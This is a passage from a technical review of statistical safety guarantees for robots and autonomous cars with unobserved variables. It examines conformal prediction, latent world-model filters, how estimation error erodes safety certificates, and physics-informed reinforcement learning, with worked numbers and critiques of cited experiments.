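The safety filter in that work turns a set of particles into a probability by conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds a new value using the ranks of earlier ones. Suppose an engineer has 99 past estimation errors and is about to make one more estimate. If the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors is therefore at most 5%. In general, with n earlier values, the bound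 at level 1 − δ is the value with rank

$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method needs no formula for the distribution of the errors. It needs only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information.

The resulting guarantee is an average over cases. If one road in five is icy and the large errors occur only on ice, a 95% bound can fail on a quarter of the icy roads and still hold on 95% of all roads.

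Earlier filters of this kind, called belief barrier functions, bounded the probability of being unsafe at each single moment. To cover a stretch of time, Vahs and colleagues store each particle's lowest safety margin since the last measurement. A particle that briefly entered the forbidden region still counts as unsafe after it leaves, so storing the lowest margin has the same effect as freezing the process. With 999 particles and δ = 0.01, conformal prediction requires 990 of them to have a stored margin of at least zero. The filter considers only commands that keep the 990 safest particles safe and picks the one closest to the planned command.

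The guarantee for one interval assumes that such a command always exists and that the particles are independent draws from the true belief. The controller chooses its command to protect these particular particles, which don't include the robot's true position. The true position may therefore be slightly less well protected than the particles, just as a statistical model fits its training data better than new data. The proof doesn't address this effect, but it is probably small with thousands of particles and a command of only two numbers.

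Extending the guarantee over several intervals requires another assumption, that a new measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Vahs and colleagues saw no violation in their tests. But if some readings lower the estimated risk, others must raise it, and a belief close to the limit can then exceed that limit. The value-function certificate avoids this assumption because it averages over all the beliefs that may follow.

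The guarantee for a whole run can also be very weak. In a third simulated task, in which the robot finds its way by bumping into walls, the required probability had to be lowered to 0.9 per interval because the robot would otherwise not have moved from its starting position. A run lasts up to ten seconds with five measurements a second, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a full-length run is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of simulated runs, depending on the settings, but the theory does not guarantee rates that high.

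### Calibrating the estimate or the model

Conformal prediction can also bound the error of a single estimate, without a belief. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* does this for a vehicle that measures its position with noise and doesn't measure its speed. The paper records the largest estimation error in each of 500 calibration runs. The 95% bound is the 476th smallest of these errors, which is 0.074, compared with an obstacle radius of 2. Because each recorded error is the largest in its run, the bound holds jointly at all sampling times of a new run, without multiplying probabilities over the steps. A further calculation covers the time between samples.

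Computing the calibration errors requires knowing the true state in those 500 runs. For a hidden road surface, this would mean fitting the test cars with instruments that measure grip. The calibration runs must also use the same controller as the final system, because a different way of driving can lead to different errors.

In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) compute barrier certificates without measuring the full state. They start with a prior over the system's unknown parameters, update it with noisy measurements of part of the state, and draw sample systems from the updated distribution. They then search for a single barrier function whose safe region is invariant in every system of a training sample, and check it on a separate test sample. If it passes for every test system, the region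 is probably invariant for the true system.

Their example is a simple nerve cell model with two state variables, only one of which can be measured. From 2,000 measurements they drew 696 training systems and 232 test systems, enough for a 95% probability of invariance with 99.9% confidence. They repeated the procedure 50 times with new measurements and found a barrier function each time. Of these, 36 passed the test, and all 36 were valid for the true system.

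The 95% expresses doubt about which system is the real one, so it differs from a long-term safety probability. The systems in this work move without randomness, so a region either is invariant or isn't. If it isn't, the same trips may fail every time. This is the extreme case of a persistent hidden variable, because all the risk depends on one unknown fact.

The guarantee also assumes that the true parameters are a random draw from the designer's prior. The 50 repetitions used one fixed set of parameters, close to the centre of that prior, so they don't test the guarantee when the prior is badly wrong. The method covers systems without a controller, and the designer must know the form of the equations in advance.

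### Filters that act on encoded images

Much recent work on "latent" safety filters uses the word differently from Jing and Nakahira, who call a variable latent when the controller can't observe it. These filters use a neural network, called a world model, that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change them. The controller computes this list, so it has the exact values. If the list omits something that matters for safety, however, the missing information is latent in Jing and Nakahira's sense.

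These filters can work well if the images show everything relevant. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), an image-based safety policy kept a simulated vehicle safe from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a policy with access to the true state.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies tasks in which an ordinary camera doesn't show the dangerous quantity. In one, a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax gets too hot. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with only an ordinary camera, but lifted it every time when an infrared camera was added.

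A filter can also benefit from training with a sensor that the finished robot doesn't have. After the world model was trained to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with only the ordinary camera. It had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it still couldn't determine the temperature, and it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with infrared input.

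In Kim and colleagues' other task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill only once it has happened. They used conformal prediction to set the filter's threshold to let through about 12% of the spills. In 50 trials with a full bottle, both the camera-only filter and one with a touch sensor let through 14%. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed the motion in 60% of trials. The camera-only filter allowed it in 18%, because calibration compensated for the missing information with a threshold that blocked most safe actions.

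An encoding may lose information about a danger that the camera recorded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block that was visible in the images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. A filter that used the planner's encoding classified both scenes the same way in every pair.

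This filter was calibrated to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions, and it accepted 1.8%. But it accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The guarantee covered only the average over all dangerous actions, and that average was low because most dangerous pushes sent the ball into the walls, which the filter could predict from the ball's position and speed.

A separate encoder that Mootz and colleagues trained only to predict safety did much better. Its filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs, missed 3% of the dangers due to the block, and refused 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the first filter. Such an encoder can recover information that the planner's encoding dropped, but not information that the sensors never measured, such as the temperature of the wax or the grip of a road that looks dry.

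*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) handles persistent hidden variables with a filter that plans against harmful outcomes. A world model predicts a range of outcomes for each action, partly because friction and mass vary unseen in the training data. The filter plans against the most harmful outcome within a calibrated part of that range. On a real robot arm, this cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. The approach doesn't require the hidden variable to be redrawn at each step, since assuming the worst at every step covers a surface that stays slippery. But the range comes from the training data, so it may not include a surface more slippery than any in those data.

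## How estimation error weakens the guarantee

The certificate's theorems assume exact Q-values, but a designer with a real car has only estimates. Even an unbiased estimate, which is right on average, can be too high in a particular case. Jing and Nakahira don't work out how much such errors weaken the guarantee, but the bound below follows from the earlier identity that adds up the margins along a trip.

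### What an error of δ costs

Suppose every estimated Q-value is within δ of the true one, for every state, action and number of steps left. In the worst case, the estimate is δ too high for the proposed action and δ too low for the reference policy's average. The true margin is then 2δ below the estimated one, so an action that barely passes the test can lower the expected safety value by up to 2δ. Over H steps these losses add up:

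$$P^{\hat\pi}(\text{whole trip safe}) \;\ge\; V^{\pi}(X_0,H) - 2\delta H \;\ge\; \hat V(X_0,H) - \delta - 2\delta H,$$

where V̂ is the estimated safety value. The separate δ appears because the designer has only an estimate of the starting value too.

Jing and Nakahira's simulation has ten steps and a tolerance of 0.2. With δ = 0.01, the loss can reach 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21, which is more than the tolerance. A designer who estimated the starting value at 0.80 could guarantee a safety probability of only 0.59.

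Losses close to this can happen. If a swerve in the earlier example put only 2% of cars off the road, the true Q-values would be 1 for driving straight and 0.98 for swerving. If both were estimated at 0.99, each estimate would be within 0.01 of the true value, but the estimated margin of swerving would be zero, so the filter would allow swerving every time. After ten swerves, only 82% of cars would still be on the road.

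The bound is slightly loose when the reference policy chooses actions at random, because the average includes the proposed action. If the reference policy takes action u with probability π(u), the largest possible error in the margin is 2δ(1 − π(u)). With five equally likely pedal commands, this error is 1.6δ, and the total loss in the simulation falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

Errors that vary at random from one state to the next do much less damage. Suppose the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the task software proposes an action with a true margin of −0.01 at every step. About 13% of these proposals would pass the test, which would lower the safety probability by about 0.013 over ten steps. Errors from confounding are more harmful because they repeat. In the drivers' log, confounding makes hard braking look too safe by 0.086 in every bend.

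A controller that acts more often needs better estimates. Ten seconds of driving contains 200 steps of 0.05 seconds, and with δ = 0.01 the bound subtracts 4 from a probability, which leaves no guarantee. The true margins also shrink, and can easily be smaller than the estimation errors, because a pedal command that lasts 0.05 seconds hardly changes the chance of an accident.

### Asking for a larger margin

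Requiring an estimated margin of at least 2δ instead of zero restores the guarantee, because no action with a negative true margin can then pass. The designer also has to raise the required estimated value at the start of the trip to at least 1 − ε + δ.

The stricter test can reject every action, even where there is no danger. A slow car in the bend is safe whichever action it takes, so the true margin of each action is zero. With δ = 0.01 and a reference policy that picks each action half the time, the estimated margins lie between −0.01 and +0.01, so neither can reach the 0.02 that the test requires.

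As with the cautious certificate built on bounds, the controller can then draw an action from the reference policy without lowering the expected safety value. Doing so reduces comfort and progress, since with Jing and Nakahira's random reference policy, a car on an open road might brake hard for no reason. A deterministic reference policy gives the controller one sensible action to fall back on.

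Using the smaller requirement of 2δ(1 − π(u)) makes rejections rarer. In the bend, this requirement is 0.01. Easing off with two steps left has a true margin of 0.0268, so its estimated margin is at least 0.0168 and it always passes. It might fail a requirement of 0.02.

A designer could instead keep the original test and use spare safety to cover the errors, as the running balance described earlier does for risky actions. In the driving simulation, the estimated starting value would need to be 0.80 + 0.21 = 1.01, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. With the tighter figure, it would need to be 0.97.

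Only differences between actions affect the margins, so if every Q-value in a state is too high by the same amount, the error cancels. A designer with a simulator can use this by trying each action against the same sequence of random disturbances, which makes the comparison more accurate than the separate estimates.

### Why an interval for one policy is not enough

The bound requires every Q-value to be accurate at once, but the confidence interval of Shi and colleagues covers only the average value of one policy. That average can be exactly right even if the estimates are 0.1 too high in half of the starting states and 0.1 too low in the other half.

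Separate intervals for each Q-value don't solve the problem either. Among 1,000 intervals at the 95% level, about 50 will miss the true value. Even a few misses matter, because the filter wrongly allows actions whose safety is overestimated. A simple correction sets each interval at the 99.995% level, so that all 1,000 contain their true values with probability at least 0.95. The intervals are then about twice as wide, or need about four times as much data to stay the same width.

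Some filters limit how often their estimates fail over a long run. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) proves such a limit for a filter that adjusts its threshold as it drives, and calls the result a soft guarantee. This guarantee doesn't limit the size of the error at any particular step.

### Estimating by simulation: the occluded crossing

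The most direct way to estimate a safety probability is to simulate many trips and count the safe ones. This works with a hidden variable if the simulator can generate it, which requires the designer to know or assume its distribution.

Wang and colleagues did this for a car approaching a crossing in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and pedestrians step out from behind it at random times and cross at 1 metre per second. The wait for the first pedestrian follows a bell curve centred on 1.5 seconds and cut off at 0 and 10 seconds, while the gaps between later pedestrians centre on 6 seconds. The car stays in its lane, so the controller sets only its speed.

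Before any test drive, the researchers built a table of safety probabilities for distances from the crossing at 2-metre intervals and speeds at intervals of 0.5 metres per second. For each entry, they ran many ten-second simulations of the stand-in policy described earlier. During a test drive, the controller looks up the probability for its current distance and speed. If that probability is below the requirement, the controller uses the neighbouring entries to find how it changes with distance and speed, and picks an acceleration that raises it fast enough.

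Besides the two rivals from the earlier comparison, which brake at any risk or ignore hidden pedestrians altogether, they tested three more:

- A planned stop brings the car to a halt at the crossing whether or not anyone is there.
- A worst-case planner assumes that a hidden pedestrian might step out at any moment, at up to 1 metre per second.
- TransFuser, a neural network that its developers trained to imitate an expert driver, steers by camera and laser sensors.

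The table shows the share of safe runs and the average travel time:

| Controller | 180 m away, 2 m/s (required: 0.90) | 120 m away, 6 m/s (required: 0.95) | 60 m away, 2 m/s (required: 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic rule | 0.98, 26.9 s | 0.98, 23.5 s | 1.00, 11.2 s |
| Braking at any risk | 1.00, 55.5 s | 0.98, 31.4 s | 0.98, 22.6 s |
| Planned stop | 0.96, 34.6 s | 0.96, 28.8 s | 0.98, 25.3 s |
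| Worst-case planner | 0.94, 38.3 s | 0.90, 29.2 s | 0.82, 27.5 s |
| TransFuser | 0.53, 33.8 s | 0.70, 19.1 s | 0.80, 8.3 s |
| Speed control only | 1.00, 32.7 s | 0.74, 9.3 s | 0.90, 14.9 s |

Among the controllers that reached the required level, the probabilistic rule was the fastest from all three starting points. Its advantage in travel time is large and unlikely to be due to sampling error.

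The worst-case planner hit pedestrians, although a planner that allows for every possible pedestrian should never hit one. Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to an inaccurate model of the car's motion. A worst-case guarantee therefore also depends on the model being right, and this planner might have done much better with a more accurate one. TransFuser's results are weak evidence about learned drivers in general, because Wang and colleagues used the published network without retraining it for this crossing, and it slowed down for trees and street lights, possibly because it mistook them for obstacles.

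The 50 trials behind each figure are too few to confirm a safety level of 0.95, though TransFuser's 0.53 can't have come from exactly 50. At the usual 95% confidence level, 49 safe runs out of 50 are compatible with any true probability from about 0.89 upward, and even 50 safe runs would be compatible with a true probability of 0.93.

The same limit applies to their test of the rule's main setting, the fraction that controls how fast the safety probability may fall towards the threshold. They tried five values between 0.05 and 1, and the share of safe runs ranged from 0.96 to 1.00. The results differed by only one or two collisions, too few to tell which setting is safest. Average travel time rose from 19.8 seconds at the lowest setting to 23.3 seconds at the highest.

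A more serious limit is that the same pedestrian model produced both the table and the tests, so the controller had the right distribution for the hidden variable, which no designer has for a real street. Wang and colleagues also tried a different pattern of arrivals and a crossing with no pedestrians, and the car drove differently in each case. But these tests were meant to show how the method responds when it accounts for a different pattern. A harder test would change the pedestrian model while keeping the table computed from the old one.

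Simulating more trips wouldn't correct a wrong distribution for the hidden variable. Suppose the hidden variable takes a new value at each step, and the simulator assigns the wrong value in a share η of cases. The estimated safety probability can then be wrong by up to η for one step and up to ηH for H steps. If the road in the bend is icy 25% of the time instead of 20%, hard braking is safe with probability 0.875 instead of 0.90. This error of 0.025 is more than twice the δ that used up the whole tolerance above.

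The table also has a smaller error. Each entry is calculated with the pedestrian process starting afresh, so the first pedestrian appears after about 2.6 seconds on average. On an actual trip, the car may already be several seconds into a gap between pedestrians, so the table's probability is slightly off for a car in mid-trip even when the pedestrian model is correct.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

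If a controller fails on a fraction ε of trips, the chance of n trips without a failure is (1 − ε)^n. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/ε. So showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε takes about 3/ε runs, all of them safe:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 3,000,000 |

If one run fails, the number of runs required rises to about 4.7/ε. With one collision, Wang and colleagues would have needed 93 runs to support a safety probability of 0.95. The controller must also be much safer than the level being tested to pass the test reliably. A controller with a true failure rate of ε/3 completes 3/ε runs without a failure only about 37% of the time.

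These figures are for testing one finished controller. Estimating a table of Q-values takes far more runs. About 53,000 runs per entry, or 53 million in total, are enough for all the entries in a 1,000-entry table to be within 0.01 of the truth with probability 0.95, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. Fewer are needed where the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Doing this many runs is easy with a small model like the bend, but not with a detailed driving simulator or real cars.

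A rule that uses the slope of the safety probability is also affected by error in the slope estimate. Wang, Chern and Nakahira point out in *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) that sampling noise grows when a designer estimates a slope by subtracting two probabilities and dividing by a small distance. With 1,000 runs per entry and a probability of 0.95, each probability estimate has a standard error of about 0.007. If the two entries are 1 metre per second apart, the slope has a standard error of about 0.01 per metre per second, and halving the grid spacing doubles that error.

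### Adding the differential equation as a penalty

A simulated trip gives information about the state where it starts and the states it passes through. Neighbouring states usually have similar safety probabilities, and for systems that move continuously, a differential equation describes exactly how they are related. With one state variable and a fixed policy it is

$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial \tau} = f(x)\,\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial x} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(x)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 \Psi}{\partial x^2},$$

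where Ψ is the safety probability, τ the time left, f the average rate at which the state changes and σ the strength of the noise. At the edge of the safe set Ψ is 0, and inside the set with no time left it is 1. The equation expresses the same fact as the recursion for V: under the policy that Ψ describes, its expected value neither rises nor falls from one instant to the next.

In 2024, Hoshino and Nakahira built this equation into reinforcement learning. They train a neural network to estimate the maximal safety probability, and the training minimises a sum of three terms:

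$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda L_{\text{equation}} + \mu L_{\text{boundary}}.$$

The first term is the usual Q-learning error on simulated trips. The second measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation at randomly chosen states and times, and the third measures how far it is from the known values at the edge and at the end. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count. Researchers call such methods "physics-informed".

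They tested the method on an unstable system with two state variables, one of which had to stay between −1 and 1 for two units of time. Ordinary deep Q-learning often failed to find a safe policy from the sparse reward alone. With the equation added, training found one, and the policy at first improved about as quickly as it did with an extra reward for staying away from the edge. With the equation, a designer doesn't have to invent such a reward. But weighting the equation too heavily made training unstable.

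The penalty also allowed them to cut the training episodes from 2 units of time to 1.5 and then to 1, while still estimating the probability of staying safe for 2 units. Shorter episodes contain fewer accidents, which matters if the training uses a real machine. As the episodes got shorter, the estimates stayed accurate with the penalty but became less accurate without it.

All this assumes that the controller observes the full state and that the designer knows f and σ. If grip is hidden, the equation would have to contain the values of f and σ for a controller that can't see the ice. If the designer fitted f to a log of drivers who could see the ice, the penalty would push the network towards the wrong answer, including in states where there are no data to correct it.

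### A bound on the worst error

For a fixed controller, which Jing and Nakahira's certificate requires, the physics-informed approach has an error bound that holds at every state and time. Wang and colleagues prove that a plain neural network can match the data as closely as one likes in the region the data cover and still be wrong by any amount outside it. They also prove that a network's largest error is limited if the network nearly satisfies both the equation and the boundary values on average and its output doesn't change too abruptly.

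The method was tried on a single number that drifts upward with random noise. The task was to estimate the probability that the number reaches 2 within a given time, which represents recovery from an unsafe state. This probability obeys the same kind of equation as the safety probability and has a known formula. The training data covered about 40% of the range of states and times used in the test. The average error was 0.003 for the network that used the equation, 0.015 for a plain network and 0.092 for a smooth curve fitted to the data.

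The bound on the largest error is much weaker than these averages. It contains the average violation of the equation raised to the power 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of state variables. If the average violation is 0.001, this factor is 0.1 for one state variable and 0.46 for seven. To halve the factor, training must make the average violation 8 times smaller with one variable and 512 times smaller with seven. The bound also contains a constant that depends on the system and may be hard to calculate. The theorem therefore shows that the error is finite and shrinks with better training, but it is unlikely to give a δ small enough for a certificate.

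### Learning to drift

Hoshino and colleagues applied physics-informed reinforcement learning to a car in CARLA with 15 state variables. In the first task, the car had to stay within 1 metre of the lane's centre through an ordinary corner for up to five seconds. The network chose among 25 combinations of steering and throttle, with a minimum throttle of 60% so that the car couldn't stay safe by hardly moving.

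The learned probabilities had the right pattern, close to 1 for a car in the middle of the lane and pointing along it, and lower near the edges, at higher speeds and at larger angles to the road. But the trained networks disagreed with one another, as mentioned earlier, so the accuracy of these probabilities is in doubt. Hoshino and colleagues left checking it to future work.

In the second task, the car entered a corner of a racing circuit at 30 metres per second, already sliding sideways, and had to stay within 8 metres of the centre line. The trained network had been given no path to follow and no reward for drifting, but it drifted through the corner from 20 different starting conditions without hitting the edge of the track.

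This driving is impressive, but it is weak evidence about the probabilities. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. At the lowest rate, six of eight networks learned nothing useful. At the best rate, a few also failed, and the published training curve leaves them out. Hoshino and colleagues then chose the network that drove best in simulation. Even without this selection, 20 safe runs out of 20 would only support the claim that the safety probability is at least about 0.86.

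They also assumed that the car's state is observable and its physical parameters are known, and they left the noise term out of the equation. Without that term, the penalty only requires the probability to stay constant along the car's predicted path. The network therefore has to learn from the simulated trips how random disturbances make an otherwise safe position near the edge risky.

A controller that only has to drive well needs estimates that rank its actions correctly most of the time, but a certificate also needs the estimated values to be accurate, because it starts by comparing a probability with 1 − ε.

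### When small training losses hide a wrong answer

Training on the equation can also produce the wrong function. The right-hand side contains only slopes and curvatures, so any constant function satisfies the equation. Only the known values at the edge and at the end rule out such a function.

Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, show that this is a practical problem. They study reach-avoid problems, in which a system has to reach a target before it enters an unsafe region. Their first test has no unsafe region and a known answer: a number that moves with random noise has to reach 2 within two units of time. They trained ten networks with each of three methods:

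| Method | Runs that learned a good policy | Error in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 10 of 10 | Larger |
| Equation and boundary values only | 4 of 10 | Small in the four good runs |
| Reinforcement learning first, then the equation | 10 of 10 | Small |

The networks violated the equation and the boundary values no more in the six failed runs than in the four good ones. A designer who looked only at these training losses would have accepted all ten runs. Hoshino and Nakahira found the failures by comparing the networks' values with simulated trips. For a certificate, a small violation of the equation therefore isn't evidence of a small δ, and the designer also needs to check the network's values against actual or simulated outcomes.

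Their second test also involves drifting, this time with seven state variables plus the time left. The car has to reach a steady drift without spinning or leaving the road. They trained the network by reinforcement learning alone for five million updates, then gradually added the equation, with an AI coding agent adjusting the weights between rounds. Adding the equation reduced the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities from 0.0657 to 0.0586. The improvement came from states far from the ones the car had visited in training. Near the visited states, reinforcement learning alone was more accurate.

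The root-mean-square error is the square root of 0.0586, or about 0.24, which is very large for a probability. Some of it may be sampling noise in the simulated trips used for comparison. But the largest error is never smaller than the root-mean-square error, so if most of the 0.24 comes from the network, δ is at least about that size, and a single allowed action could lower the safety probability by up to 0.48. A network this inaccurate may still be useful for driving, but it can't support a safety certificate.

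The road's friction is one of the seven state variables. It stays constant during each trip and varies between 0.5 and 0.6 from trip to trip, and the controller knows its value. For a controller that doesn't, averaging the network's probabilities over a belief about the friction would overstate safety, because each probability assumes that the car's later actions suit the friction it is on. In the bend, the same mistake would give 0.9776, the safety probability for a driver who can see the ice, instead of 0.9712.
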